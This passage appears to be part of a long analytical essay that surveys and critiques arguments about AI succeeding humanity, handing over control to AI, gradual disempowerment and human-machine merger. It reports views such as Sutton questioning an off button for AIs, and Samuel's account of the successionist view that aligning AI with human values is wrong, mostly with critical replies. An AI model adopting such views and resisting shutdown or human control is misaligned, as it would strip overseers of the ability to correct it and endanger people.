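Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". This conclusion is broad enough that someone who expects humans to merge with machines could accept it. Sutton adds that the outcome could be good or bad.

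Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries have no world government or shared idea of how to live, yet they have agreed to ban chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Banning something as profitable as AI would be harder, so the first step shows only that stopping would be difficult, not impossible. The fourth step fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than human history. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, because power also comes from money, votes, armies and friends. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes an event where Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, agreed with much of what Sutton had said but questioned the habit of equating intelligence with dominance.

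Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from the four steps. He asks people to look at it from the point of view of the universe, in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls animals and plants replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People, for example, have children without knowing how intelligence works. The makers of a designed mind understand it, so they can change it deliberately, and it can design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud to have started this.

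Present-day AI fits the description badly. Developers train a language model on huge quantities of data rather than writing its abilities into it. They can copy the result perfectly, but they understand only a small part of what goes on inside it. By Sutton's definition, that makes it a replicator. He could answer that his second step is about the future, but then it is too early to be proud of that step, because researchers haven't taken it yet.

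Sutton also says that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien is "our choice". Patel replied that kinship offers little reassurance, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing over power to it. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls nations or atom bombs, and that he was open to change because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad". Patel responded that a Russian fed up with the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

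Sutton conceded that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This fits poorly with the first step of his argument, that nobody can decide on humanity's behalf. If humanity cannot refuse, it is hard to see how succession could be voluntary for those who don't want it.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI research company and a podcast called The Trajectory, believes the moral aim of advanced AI is to build a "worthy successor" to humanity rather than just any machine. He uses Moravec's phrase for an intelligence so capable and so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life.

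He looks for two traits. One is consciousness, because nothing would matter to anyone in a universe of clever machines that felt nothing. The other is what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He thinks that most of what is valuable is still undiscovered and that human minds are too limited to find it. So he doesn't favour every kind of succession, and his conversation with the writer Robert Wright, published as *AI After Us* (2026), included a segment on the scenarios to avoid.

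In 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion above the Golden Gate Bridge. AI researchers, philosophers and technologists spent a Sunday afternoon discussing the end of humanity, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella told the reporter that the event was about "posthuman transition", not an AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

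Even on The Trajectory, not every guest who talks about a successor means a replacement for humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the successor there as a whole civilisation growing wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people to think more clearly. In Vox, Sigal Samuel defines successionism much more strongly, as the view that AI is "our rightful heir" and that it is wrong even to align it with human values, whether or not people go extinct as a result. Torres (2026) quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*.

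A milder view, which some people call handoverism, is that AI should take control while people live on under it. This view accepts human marginalisation, and it seems to be fairly common among people who build AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that one of them, at a large AI company, called rule by a hopefully benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but still much better than everyone dying, which expresses resignation rather than enthusiasm. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo puts support for handover at 30 to 40% of the AI safety community, though this is a personal estimate and not a survey result. Williams also doubts the sincerity of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in rejecting the view.

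The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for handover on its merits. They would give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger thinks this would be much better than fixing present values in place or keeping humans in charge. The argument depends on how well the machines reason about right and wrong, and a very capable machine could still do this badly.

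### Whether the more capable should inherit

Successionists still have to explain why more capable machines ought to inherit the future. They could argue that more intelligent beings have a stronger claim to it, but then clever people would have a stronger claim than everyone else, and I doubt that many successionists would accept that. A better argument is that a future run by machines would contain more of what matters, though whether that is true depends on what the machines are like.

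In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander asks what machine successors would have to be like for us to welcome them. The essay opens with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine taking either side. In one story, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, argue about politics, put up monuments and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The machines in both stories are more capable than people, so greater capability can't explain why the first story is better.

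Alexander would want several things from a successor:

- **Consciousness.** Its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. If all sufficiently clever information processing is conscious, there is no problem, but consciousness may belong to only a few kinds.
- **Individuality.** Alexander would more willingly accept many distinct AIs than a single one. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but together they might be more like a hive than a nation.
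- **Art, philosophy and curiosity.** Any machine with a goal will study physics, because physics is useful. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and ruthless training for a single goal could remove it.
- **No force.** Alexander is most willing to accept replacement by an AI that doesn't impose it.

The last condition comes from a thought experiment in which an alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and compares calling this specieist to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He also argues that aliens who would do this are less superior than they think.

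Successionists can fairly answer part of this by saying that people would make the machines and pass on their culture to them, whereas an invading fleet has no connection with its victims. They can add that every generation gives way to its children, and nobody regards that as a conquest. Faggella can also accept most of Alexander's list, since consciousness is already one of his own requirements. But he would have difficulty checking that a machine met it, because there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, and a model trained on human writing would describe its feelings fluently whether or not it had any.

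Sutton's answer is more radical. A Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, reports that Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people usually object to being killed for reasons other than protecting their DNA. The comparison with children also leaves out that societies restrain adult children who become violent, and that no child could kill everyone before somebody intervened.

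In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an explanation of the view's appeal. People who build AI and also believe it may be dangerous are under strain, so they look for a story in which they are heroes and the future is good, and successionism is one such story. This may well be true of some believers, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong, because people can hold a correct view for comforting reasons.

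Alexander expects that acceptable successors won't appear by default, and that making them would take the same work as making AI that people can trust. That gives successionists a reason to support alignment research. It also gives them a reason to be patient, because a good successor would still be worth creating after another century of checking. Sutton would presumably reply with the first step of his argument, that nobody is in a position to make everyone else wait.

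## The case that enhancement prepares people's displacement

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He asked researchers to stop, which Sutton thinks nobody can make them do. Joy and later critics accept much of the forecast that Moravec welcomed. They also think the early benefits are part of the danger, because people who have come to rely on them will find it hard to refuse what comes next.

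### Joy's warning

As Dixon (2000) set it out in *Manifest Technology*, Joy's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially, so by 2030 machines will be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.
2. This makes three technologies practical, all with great benefits. Genetics promises better crops and longer lives, nanotechnology promises cheap solar power and stronger immune systems, and robots promise leisure.
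3. The profits attract more investment, which speeds up the work.
4. The same knowledge lets a small group cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.
5. Engineered germs, tiny machines and robots can copy themselves, so one accident can spread everywhere.
6. Once an intelligent robot exists, a robot species is only a small step away.
7. Humanity should therefore give up the most dangerous research before an arms race makes stopping very hard.

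Most of Joy's argument doesn't need a two-stage account. An engineered plague, for example, would kill people whether or not they had been enhanced first. The Register (2000) noted that some readers had seized on a single quotation about human control of machines, although Joy's main concern was self-replication. But that quotation is the part of the essay most relevant to displacement.

The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, a former Berkeley mathematician who moved to the woods of Montana and sent mail bombs from 1978 to 1995, killing three people. The Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), signed "FC", after he threatened to kill again if no newspaper published it. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and received a life sentence. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and thought its reasoning deserved an answer despite its author.

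Kaczynski supposes that machines learn to do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to take the decisions back, and turning the machines off would be suicide. If people do keep control, he expects a tiny elite to hold it and to have no need for anyone else.

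The passage goes further than Butler's claim that people depend on machines, because in it the machines also make the decisions. A sensible person might agree to each step it describes, so the passage explains how the benefits themselves could lead to a loss of control.

People can depend on machines in general without accepting every decision a machine makes. A hospital can't do without computers, but it can replace a diagnostic program that keeps making mistakes, as long as someone there can recognise the mistakes. Kaczynski expects decisions to become too complex for people to make, but judging a result is often easier than producing it. Patients who couldn't design a painkiller can tell whether their headache has gone. Economic policies are much harder to judge because their effects take years to appear and have many causes, so his argument is more convincing there.

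### Kurzweil's narrower bans

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy about what was technically possible and said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. They disagreed about how much research to give up. Kurzweil thought abandoning whole fields would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and ruin the economy of any country that tried it. He also expected the work to continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have it to themselves.

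Kurzweil preferred narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Engineers could also make self-copying machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, so that they couldn't multiply without permission. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he thought was far less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that these viruses seldom kill anyone, but expected people to respond much more strongly to a deadly threat. This is reasonable if people have time to respond, but they might not have any if the threat is a lethal self-copying machine.

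Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, points out that such defences may only restore the safety people had before. If engineers invent tiny robots that could eat the biosphere, and then invent others to police them, everyone is about as safe as at the start, but at greater expense. Verdoux still favours enhancement, because they think the alternatives, including Joy's, are more dangerous.

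Kurzweil's reply deals with accidents and terrorists but hardly touches on dependence. He quotes a passage in which Kaczynski argues that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since medicine, for example, relies on chemistry, physics and computer science, and on a rich society to pay for them. Kurzweil agrees that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but thinks the benefits are worth the risks.

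This concession helps the critics, because if medicine can't advance without the rest of technology, then accepting the medicine also means accepting the machines that may make people unnecessary. But Kurzweil's narrow bans work only if people can separate some of the bad technology from the good.

Brown and Duguid (2000) reply differently in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accusing Joy of ignoring how society shapes technology. Forecasters in the 1950s predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties greatly slowed the industry. More recently, consumer boycotts had put the makers of genetically modified food on the defensive.

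Brown and Duguid wrongly thought machines were about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Their examples of resistance have held up better, but people resisted nuclear power and genetically modified food because they feared them. It may be much harder to organise resistance to a technology that people enjoy using.

### Harari's route from health to algorithms

*Homo Deus* (2015), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, starts from the claim that humanity has largely overcome famine, plague and war. According to LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, he expects people to pursue immortality, engineered happiness and godlike powers next.

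To become healthier and happier, people rely on programs that understand them better than they understand themselves. Someone might begin with a watch that detects an irregular heartbeat, and later ask a program which job to take or whom to marry. Mann's notes on the book, *homo deus yuval noah harari*, describe authority quietly shifting from people to algorithms because the algorithms get better results. This is essentially Kaczynski's mechanism, with health and happiness as the motive.

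Next, most people lose their usefulness as workers and soldiers, as they do in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Harari argues that intelligence is separating from consciousness, so a machine that feels nothing can do the work. Most people would then belong to what he calls a "useless class", though the system would still value a small elite of upgraded superhumans.

Harari also describes a creed called Dataism, whose followers value the flow of information above everything else. In a passage quoted by the blog Afflictor, he says Dataists regard humans as mere tools for building a network that may eventually fill the galaxy. Once the network could maintain itself, it would no longer need humans, even upgraded ones.

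Harari argues for some of these steps and only describes others. He gives a plausible reason for people to hand over decisions, the same reason they already follow a navigation app's directions. He separates intelligence from consciousness partly on the grounds that organisms are algorithms and that an algorithm gives the same answer whatever it runs on. This supports the claim that machines could be as intelligent as people, but not that they would feel nothing. If a brain is an algorithm and its material doesn't matter, a machine running the same algorithm might be conscious too.

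He has more difficulty explaining why the elite would survive. If algorithms outperform people at everything, the upgraded few are useful only if their upgrades keep pace with the algorithms. If upgrades can keep pace, they could make other people useful too, unless those people can't afford them or the law bars them from having them. The elite might survive because it owns the machines, but then its survival would depend mostly on property rather than enhancement.

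The step in which everyone disappears has the least support. Harari describes what a Dataist would value but doesn't show that many people will become Dataists or follow the creed to the end. Sydney Review of Books' *A Big History of the Future* notes that he doesn't speculate about exactly how algorithms would remake society. However, Peng (2016), in *on homo deus*, reports that Harari insists the book isn't a prediction, because knowing about a possible future can change it. If the book describes only a possibility, it needs less proof than a prediction would, but it also gives readers less reason for alarm.

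Harari has a separate objection to the hope that people can stay in charge by upgrading themselves. Chace, in *Week Three*, quotes his argument that once people can redesign their will, they can no longer treat it as the final authority, because they can always change what they want. But a smoker who takes a pill to weaken the craving is already redesigning a desire, and few people would say the smoker has lost control. Harari's objection is much stronger if an employer or a government does the redesigning.

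History gives some support to the idea that people get used to changes that once disturbed them. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, the critic Adam Kirsch recalls that "test tube babies" seemed sinister to many people in 1978, and that some eight million people have since been born through IVF. He expects gene editing to follow the same course, but so far it hasn't. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, he met worldwide condemnation and went to prison. IVF is also a rather weak precedent for replacement, because the children it produces are ordinary human beings.

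### Torres on two kinds of extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher at Case Western Reserve University, goes further than Joy or Harari, claiming that transhumanism implies the extinction of *Homo sapiens* even if people merge with machines. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would cause both. If everyone moved into computers and the last biological human then died, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

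Torres thinks that transhumanists hide this difference by using "humanity" in an unusual way. Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed every human being, because the superintelligence would count as humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Someone working to replace our species can therefore agree with someone trying to save it that human extinction would be terrible.

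Torres is right about this ambiguity, and we can resolve it by asking anyone who promises to protect humanity whether they mean the species. It is harder to show that merger would end the species. Torres argues that uploaded minds, with no bodies and with porous boundaries between them, would be a new species, "digital posthumans". But even if some people became digital posthumans, *Homo sapiens* would die out only if the rest also merged or died.

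Torres has reasons to expect this. They think the rich would reserve uploading for themselves and treat everyone else as disposable, and they quote Kurzweil's warning that people who refuse to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Both predictions may be correct, but they are about power and competition, and a person can want to merge with a machine without wanting either to come true.

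Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionism" to people with different views. It fits the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that if artificial creatures could have better lives than people, we should "engineer our extinction" and leave them the planet's resources. It fits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, less well. Torres quotes him as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, but someone who would do this only as a last resort doesn't necessarily want it to happen.

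Torres's own ethics weaken the charge further. With some qualifications, they believe that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres would see nothing bad in the species dying out because everyone freely decided not to have children. By the same reasoning, a voluntary merger in which nobody suffered or died wouldn't be bad. Torres can still object to coercion, and can object that uploading kills people, since they doubt that an uploaded person survives, but they can't object to the end of *Homo sapiens* in itself.

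### Altman's tools

On May 1, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) thinks Altman was trying to calm people worried about layoffs. Torres contrasts the statement with Altman's earlier remarks, including a 2017 post about merging with machines.

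Altman could consistently hold both views, since the 2026 statement is about what OpenAI means to build and the 2017 post is about where the technology may lead. He may also have changed his mind in nine years. But Torres has better evidence in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An employer could use such a system as a tool, but could also use it to replace many employees.

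Torres also argues that everyday use of AI is conditioning people to accept a digital future. Students let chatbots think for them, lonely people befriend chatbots, and each new use seems trivial until people get used to it. Torres reports a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. When Torres asked their own class of 350 whether anyone knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, about two-thirds raised their hands.

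That show of hands doesn't show how many students cheated, because many could have been thinking of the same few classmates. More importantly, none of these figures show that using AI makes people more willing to accept replacement. Someone can ask a chatbot for help with an essay every day and still be horrified by the idea of uploading. Researchers could test the claim by surveying whether heavy users are more willing than others to see machines take humanity's place, and whether they became more willing as they used AI more.

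Torres accepts some enhancements, including pacemakers, cochlear implants and brain electrodes for Parkinson's disease, because these improve human life without turning people into something else. So even in Torres's view, enhancement leads to displacement only if it goes far enough, and it is hard to say where a series of useful improvements should stop.

### Two replies to the critics

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, by the philosopher Murilo Vilaça (March 2026), replies to Torres's journal article. Vilaça complains that Torres makes sweeping claims about what philosophers have neglected without reviewing the literature, and represents transhumanists with just two texts by Bostrom. Vilaça found 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework", but this does little to refute Torres, since a paper can contain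 both phrases without saying anything useful about extinction.

Vilaça is more persuasive about labels. Torres groups transhumanism with several other movements and suggests that some versions of them are pro-extinctionist. Vilaça replies that what is true of some members of a group may not be true of the whole group. He also objects to the term "digital eugenics", which makes a view sound wicked before anyone has examined it.

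Vilaça has a personal stake in this, because Torres applied the term to a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza. They imagined that human extinction was imminent and irreversible, and argued that making silicon successors to preserve some human value would then be better than doing nothing. This is a good counterexample to Torres's picture, because Lavazza and Vilaça can want humanity to have successors without wanting it to end, just as people who make a will don't usually want to die. However, Vilaça doesn't refute the distinction between terminal and final extinction, and he agrees that disagreement over what it means to be human is one of the problems in the debate.

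Kirsch instead compares transhumanists with antihumanists, who think that the world might be better off without people. In his account, both expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but transhumanists think this will happen "by climbing instead of falling". The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects this comparison in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), arguing that new forms of life needn't wipe out old ones. Bacteria still flourish some two billion years after more complex cells appeared, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He adds that most transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humans necessary or desirable, although he cites no survey of them.

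Ćirković's examples show that extinction isn't inevitable, but they may be poor comparisons. Bacteria and complex cells mostly live in different ways, whereas posthumans might want the same land and energy as people. Other human species may be a closer comparison. Neanderthals and several others once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* and are now extinct, though researchers still dispute how far our ancestors were responsible.

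Ćirković's first defence is that ordinary people will have a place in the future. The second, in case they don't, is that a world without humans in the strict sense could still have human values. This may be true, but it treats terminal extinction as acceptable if the successors are good enough, a position Torres would immediately recognise.

### What permission commits people to

Someone can permit a choice without wanting everyone to make it, just as a government can allow emigration without wanting everyone to leave. Kirsch quotes the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, which favours wide personal choice over how people use technology in their own lives. He also describes the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg's argument for a right to modify one's own body. Sandberg bases this right on the same freedom that protects disabled people from compulsory surgery, so anyone who accepts his argument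 must also defend people who refuse enhancement.

Critics worry that enhancement could disadvantage people who refuse it, even if its supporters don't intend that. Few people who bought cars wanted to make life harder for those without one, but as most people came to drive, shops moved out of town and bus services closed. Similarly, if most surgeons had implants that steadied their hands, hospitals might stop hiring surgeons without them, and a right to refuse the implants would be worth little to someone who wanted to operate. Supporters of enhancement who expect this kind of pressure may not want it, but they should explain how they would protect people who refuse.

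Children are a harder case because Sandberg defends a right to change one's own body, and an embryo can't choose. If nearly all parents made large changes to their children's genes, unenhanced people could disappear within a few generations, even if nobody died early, no government forced anyone, and the parents only wanted healthy children.

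## The transhumanist reply that people will merge or evolve with machines

Many transhumanists expect people to change themselves, not just their children through embryo editing, and to do so quickly enough to keep up with AI. They mostly accept that machines will become far more capable than people are now, but deny that this will make people unnecessary. Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued that people can merge with machines and share in their progress. David Pearce thinks people will use AI to redesign their own biology, and that digital computers will never have the kind of mind that could replace humanity.

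### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil gives the most detailed forecast of merger in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and produce robots the size of blood cells, which would enter the brain through its capillaries. The robots would keep people healthy, create virtual worlds from inside the nervous system and let brains communicate directly over the internet. The brain's capacity is more or less fixed, but Kurzweil thought machine intelligence was doubling every year, so he concluded that the machine part of each person's mind would be the larger part by the 2030s. The "Singularity" is his name for the later point when progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

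In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the main dates from his earlier book and emphasises a link between computers in the cloud and the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. Through this link, he writes, AI will become "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor.

| | 2005 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | By the end of the 2020s | By 2029 |
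| The link to the brain | Tiny robots in the capillaries | Virtual neurons in the cloud, from the 2030s |
| Machine part of the mind in the 2030s | Larger than the biological part | Thousands of times larger |
| The Singularity, 2045 | That year's new machine intelligence is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005 | People's minds are millions of times as powerful |

The 2024 figures fit the earlier book's growth rate. Anything that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which would take the machine part from thousands of times the biological part in the mid-2030s to millions of times in the mid-2040s.

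So far, Kurzweil's forecast has held up better on AI than on merger. In 2005, many people thought his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 was wildly optimistic, but in 2024 he told Science Friday that most people now expected it sooner. He also expected good working models of the entire brain by the mid-2020s, and cheap table-top machines that could make almost anything. Neither exists, and neither do the robots he predicted in the capillaries. If AI stays on schedule and the link to the brain doesn't, human-level AI will arrive before people can merge with it.

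Kurzweil expects little lasting resistance, because merger would come through many small steps, "each seemingly benign and modest in scope". He also expects the price to fall. In 2005, he estimated that a new technology took about a decade to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and that the delay would shrink to two or three years by 2025. Falling prices are a fair answer to the worry that only the rich will merge, but they don't help people who could afford to merge and don't want to. The small steps are also what worried Kaczynski, who thought people would give up control through a series of sensible decisions.

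### Musk's faster link

Musk wants merger as a defence against AI. He explained why in 2017 to the blog Wait But Why, soon after starting the brain-implant company Neuralink. As Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* reports it, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI will greatly surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to stop people building it.
2. People communicate with computers extremely slowly, for example by moving two thumbs on a phone.
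3. An AI that finds people too slow to talk to will go its own way, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them.
4. A fast enough link would make the AI feel like part of its user.
5. If billions of people had such a link, they would decide the future together, and no small group could monopolise AI.

Musk compares the AI to the cortex, which does most of a person's deliberate thinking, and the person to the older limbic system, which produces hunger and fear. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". Similarly, someone whose AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it. Musk thought the alternative was to become useless or a kind of pet, like a house cat, though he called this "a good outcome, by the way". According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he has also compared the possible fate of humans to that of gorillas and chimpanzees, which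 people have pushed into small habitats.

Musk said in 2024 that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI could communicate at terabits per second, so that for the AI "It's like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). If a person communicates at ten bits per second and an AI at a trillion, a brain-computer link that made the person a million times faster would still leave them a hundred thousand times slower than the AI. When Wait But Why raised a similar objection about the speed of thought, Musk conceded that the link wouldn't solve every problem but said it was "directionally correct".

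The blogger mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, objects that adding channels for information doesn't make a brain more capable. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, so information enters and leaves their brains at about the same rate as in humans. They think differently because their brains are structured differently, and mdserruya writes that "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." This is a good reply to investors who expect implants to make people smarter. Musk could answer that the AI will supply the intelligence and that the link is meant to keep the AI aligned with what people want.

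But two parties can communicate quickly and still have different aims, as divorcing couples do. Through a fast link, an AI could also change what its user wanted instead of doing what the user wanted. An AI and its user would differ from the cortex and the limbic system, which evolved together in one body and die with it. An AI in a data centre would go on running after its user's death.

The last step, about spreading power widely, is more persuasive. One person with a superhuman AI could dominate everyone else, but this would be harder if everyone had one. However, people could get the same protection from ordinary AI assistants on their phones, as long as the assistants were good and obeyed their owners. The argument therefore supports sharing AI, but gives little reason to use implants.

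Musk told Wait But Why that people should not develop superintelligence long before the link was ready. He expected people without disabilities to be using the technology in eight to ten years, or by 2027. Neuralink's president has since spoken of a first healthy recipient in another three to four years, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. He now seems to expect the outcome Neuralink was meant to prevent, unless he means that merged people will be in control and no longer count as human.

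### Altman's merge and Merge Labs

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman described two futures. In one, people serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (the image Musk used again in 2026) and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch". In the other, they work out how to merge successfully. Altman thought merger was probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and it would be better for them to form one team whose members care about each other.

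That is a reason to want people and AI to have the same aims, but it doesn't show that merger would bring this about. Altman's idea of merger is also very loose. It might mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Friends are still separate beings, and one can become much more powerful than the other.

Altman believed that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. He admitted that he had been "getting extremely addicted to the internet" and had to work hard to resist. He called this co-evolution, since people improve the algorithms in return. But if feeds determine how people feel, people are losing influence over their own lives, which is closer to being marginalised than to merging as equals.

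Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* claims that even Altman's good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. Altman's post doesn't go that far. It says that people will design their own descendants, but it also counts close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, and someone with such a friendship would still be human.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge Labs' long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs is trying to combine biology, devices and AI to build brain-computer interfaces that carry much more information than existing ones. OpenAI said it invested because such interfaces would give anyone a natural way to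 interact with AI, and because computers become more useful whenever people can express their intentions more directly. It also promised to work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research.

The announcement describes a better way of using a computer and doesn't mention competing species or fading into a branch of the evolutionary tree. A better way of using a computer is a good reason to invest, but it is not a plan for keeping people in charge. The approach would also rely on AI to work out what users intend from "limited and noisy signals". The weaker the signal, the more of the message the AI has to supply, and users might find it hard to tell a good guess about their wishes from the AI's own suggestion.

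### What the human part would contribute

If Kurzweil's figures are right, the biological part of a merged mind would supply less than a thousandth of its capacity in the 2030s and less than a millionth by 2045. According to a chapter of the 2005 book in The Kurzweil Library, the machine part would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century.

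A small part can still be in charge, as a captain is of a huge ship, so a better test is to imagine removing each part in turn. Without the machine part, the person becomes an ordinary human again. If the machine part could think and act just as well without the biological part, the biological part has become unnecessary. Kurzweil's forecast seems to reach this point, since he expects people to back up the contents of their brains and run them on faster hardware.

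Kurzweil would reply that nobody has lost anything. In a passage that Nautilus quotes from his 2024 book, he writes that the AIs "will become part of us", so whatever they do, we will be doing. On this view, merging with AI replaces a person no more than growing up replaces a child. Whether that is true depends on whether a person can survive the gradual replacement of their parts.

His reply to the question of whether people would still be human is weaker. He prefers to define humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations, and succeeds. By this definition, merger could never end humanity, however little of anyone's body or brain remained. Torres complained about this ambiguity, and the definition can't reassure anyone who was worried about losing the body and brain.

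Another reply is that the human part has something the machine needs. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which is sympathetic to merger, points out that people know a great deal they have never written down and may not even know they know. It suggests that a closer link might let AI use this tacit knowledge, and that headsets and earphones that read brain signals might be enough, without surgery. This could keep people useful for a time. But a machine that can read someone's tacit knowledge can presumably also store it, after which it no longer needs the person. The link would therefore make the human part dispensable sooner, much as a chatbot that drafts replies for service staff can learn from them.

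The human part might also contribute goals. Someone still has to want something, however clever the machine becomes, and people may go on wanting things indefinitely. I think this is the best argument for a lasting merger, and it doesn't require the biological part to be powerful. But it does require that the machine can't change those goals, which would be hard to ensure in a system wired into the brain, given that Altman already found a phone hard to resist.

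Kurzweil's merger looks very much like a two-stage account described from the point of view of the person who merges. The machine part at first helps the biological part, then outgrows it, and finally does nearly everything. Kurzweil and Torres disagree mainly about whether that person still exists at the end.

The reply offers no such consolation to people who refuse to merge. Kurzweil expects unenhanced people to be unable to follow what is happening. Hyperdimensional warns that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try to merge. It hopes that people will be able to opt out, but calls the possibility that they won't "the thing that worries me most".

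### Pearce's co-evolution

Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, discusses three futures. In Kurzweil's fusion, implants and then uploading remove the distinction between biological and other machines. In replacement, software improves itself so quickly that it makes people irrelevant, as Good and Yudkowsky feared, or it defeats them in the war de Garis described. Pearce considers both fusion and replacement unlikely. He expects co-evolution, in which people use AI to rewrite their own genes and brains, and their successors are also their biological descendants.

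People evolve far more slowly than software improves, and Pearce doesn't think designer babies would close the gap. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he estimates that changes passed on to children would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to add up to superintelligence. He relies instead on adults who edit their own genes. AI would help them design changes that make them more intelligent, and they would then build better editing tools and better AI. Pearce supports this with the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

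Pearce gives an example of how the editing might go. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. A person who wanted the same benefit might also add a pain-reducing variant of another gene, SCN9A. That change could have other side effects, and there are soon too many combinations to work out without a computer.

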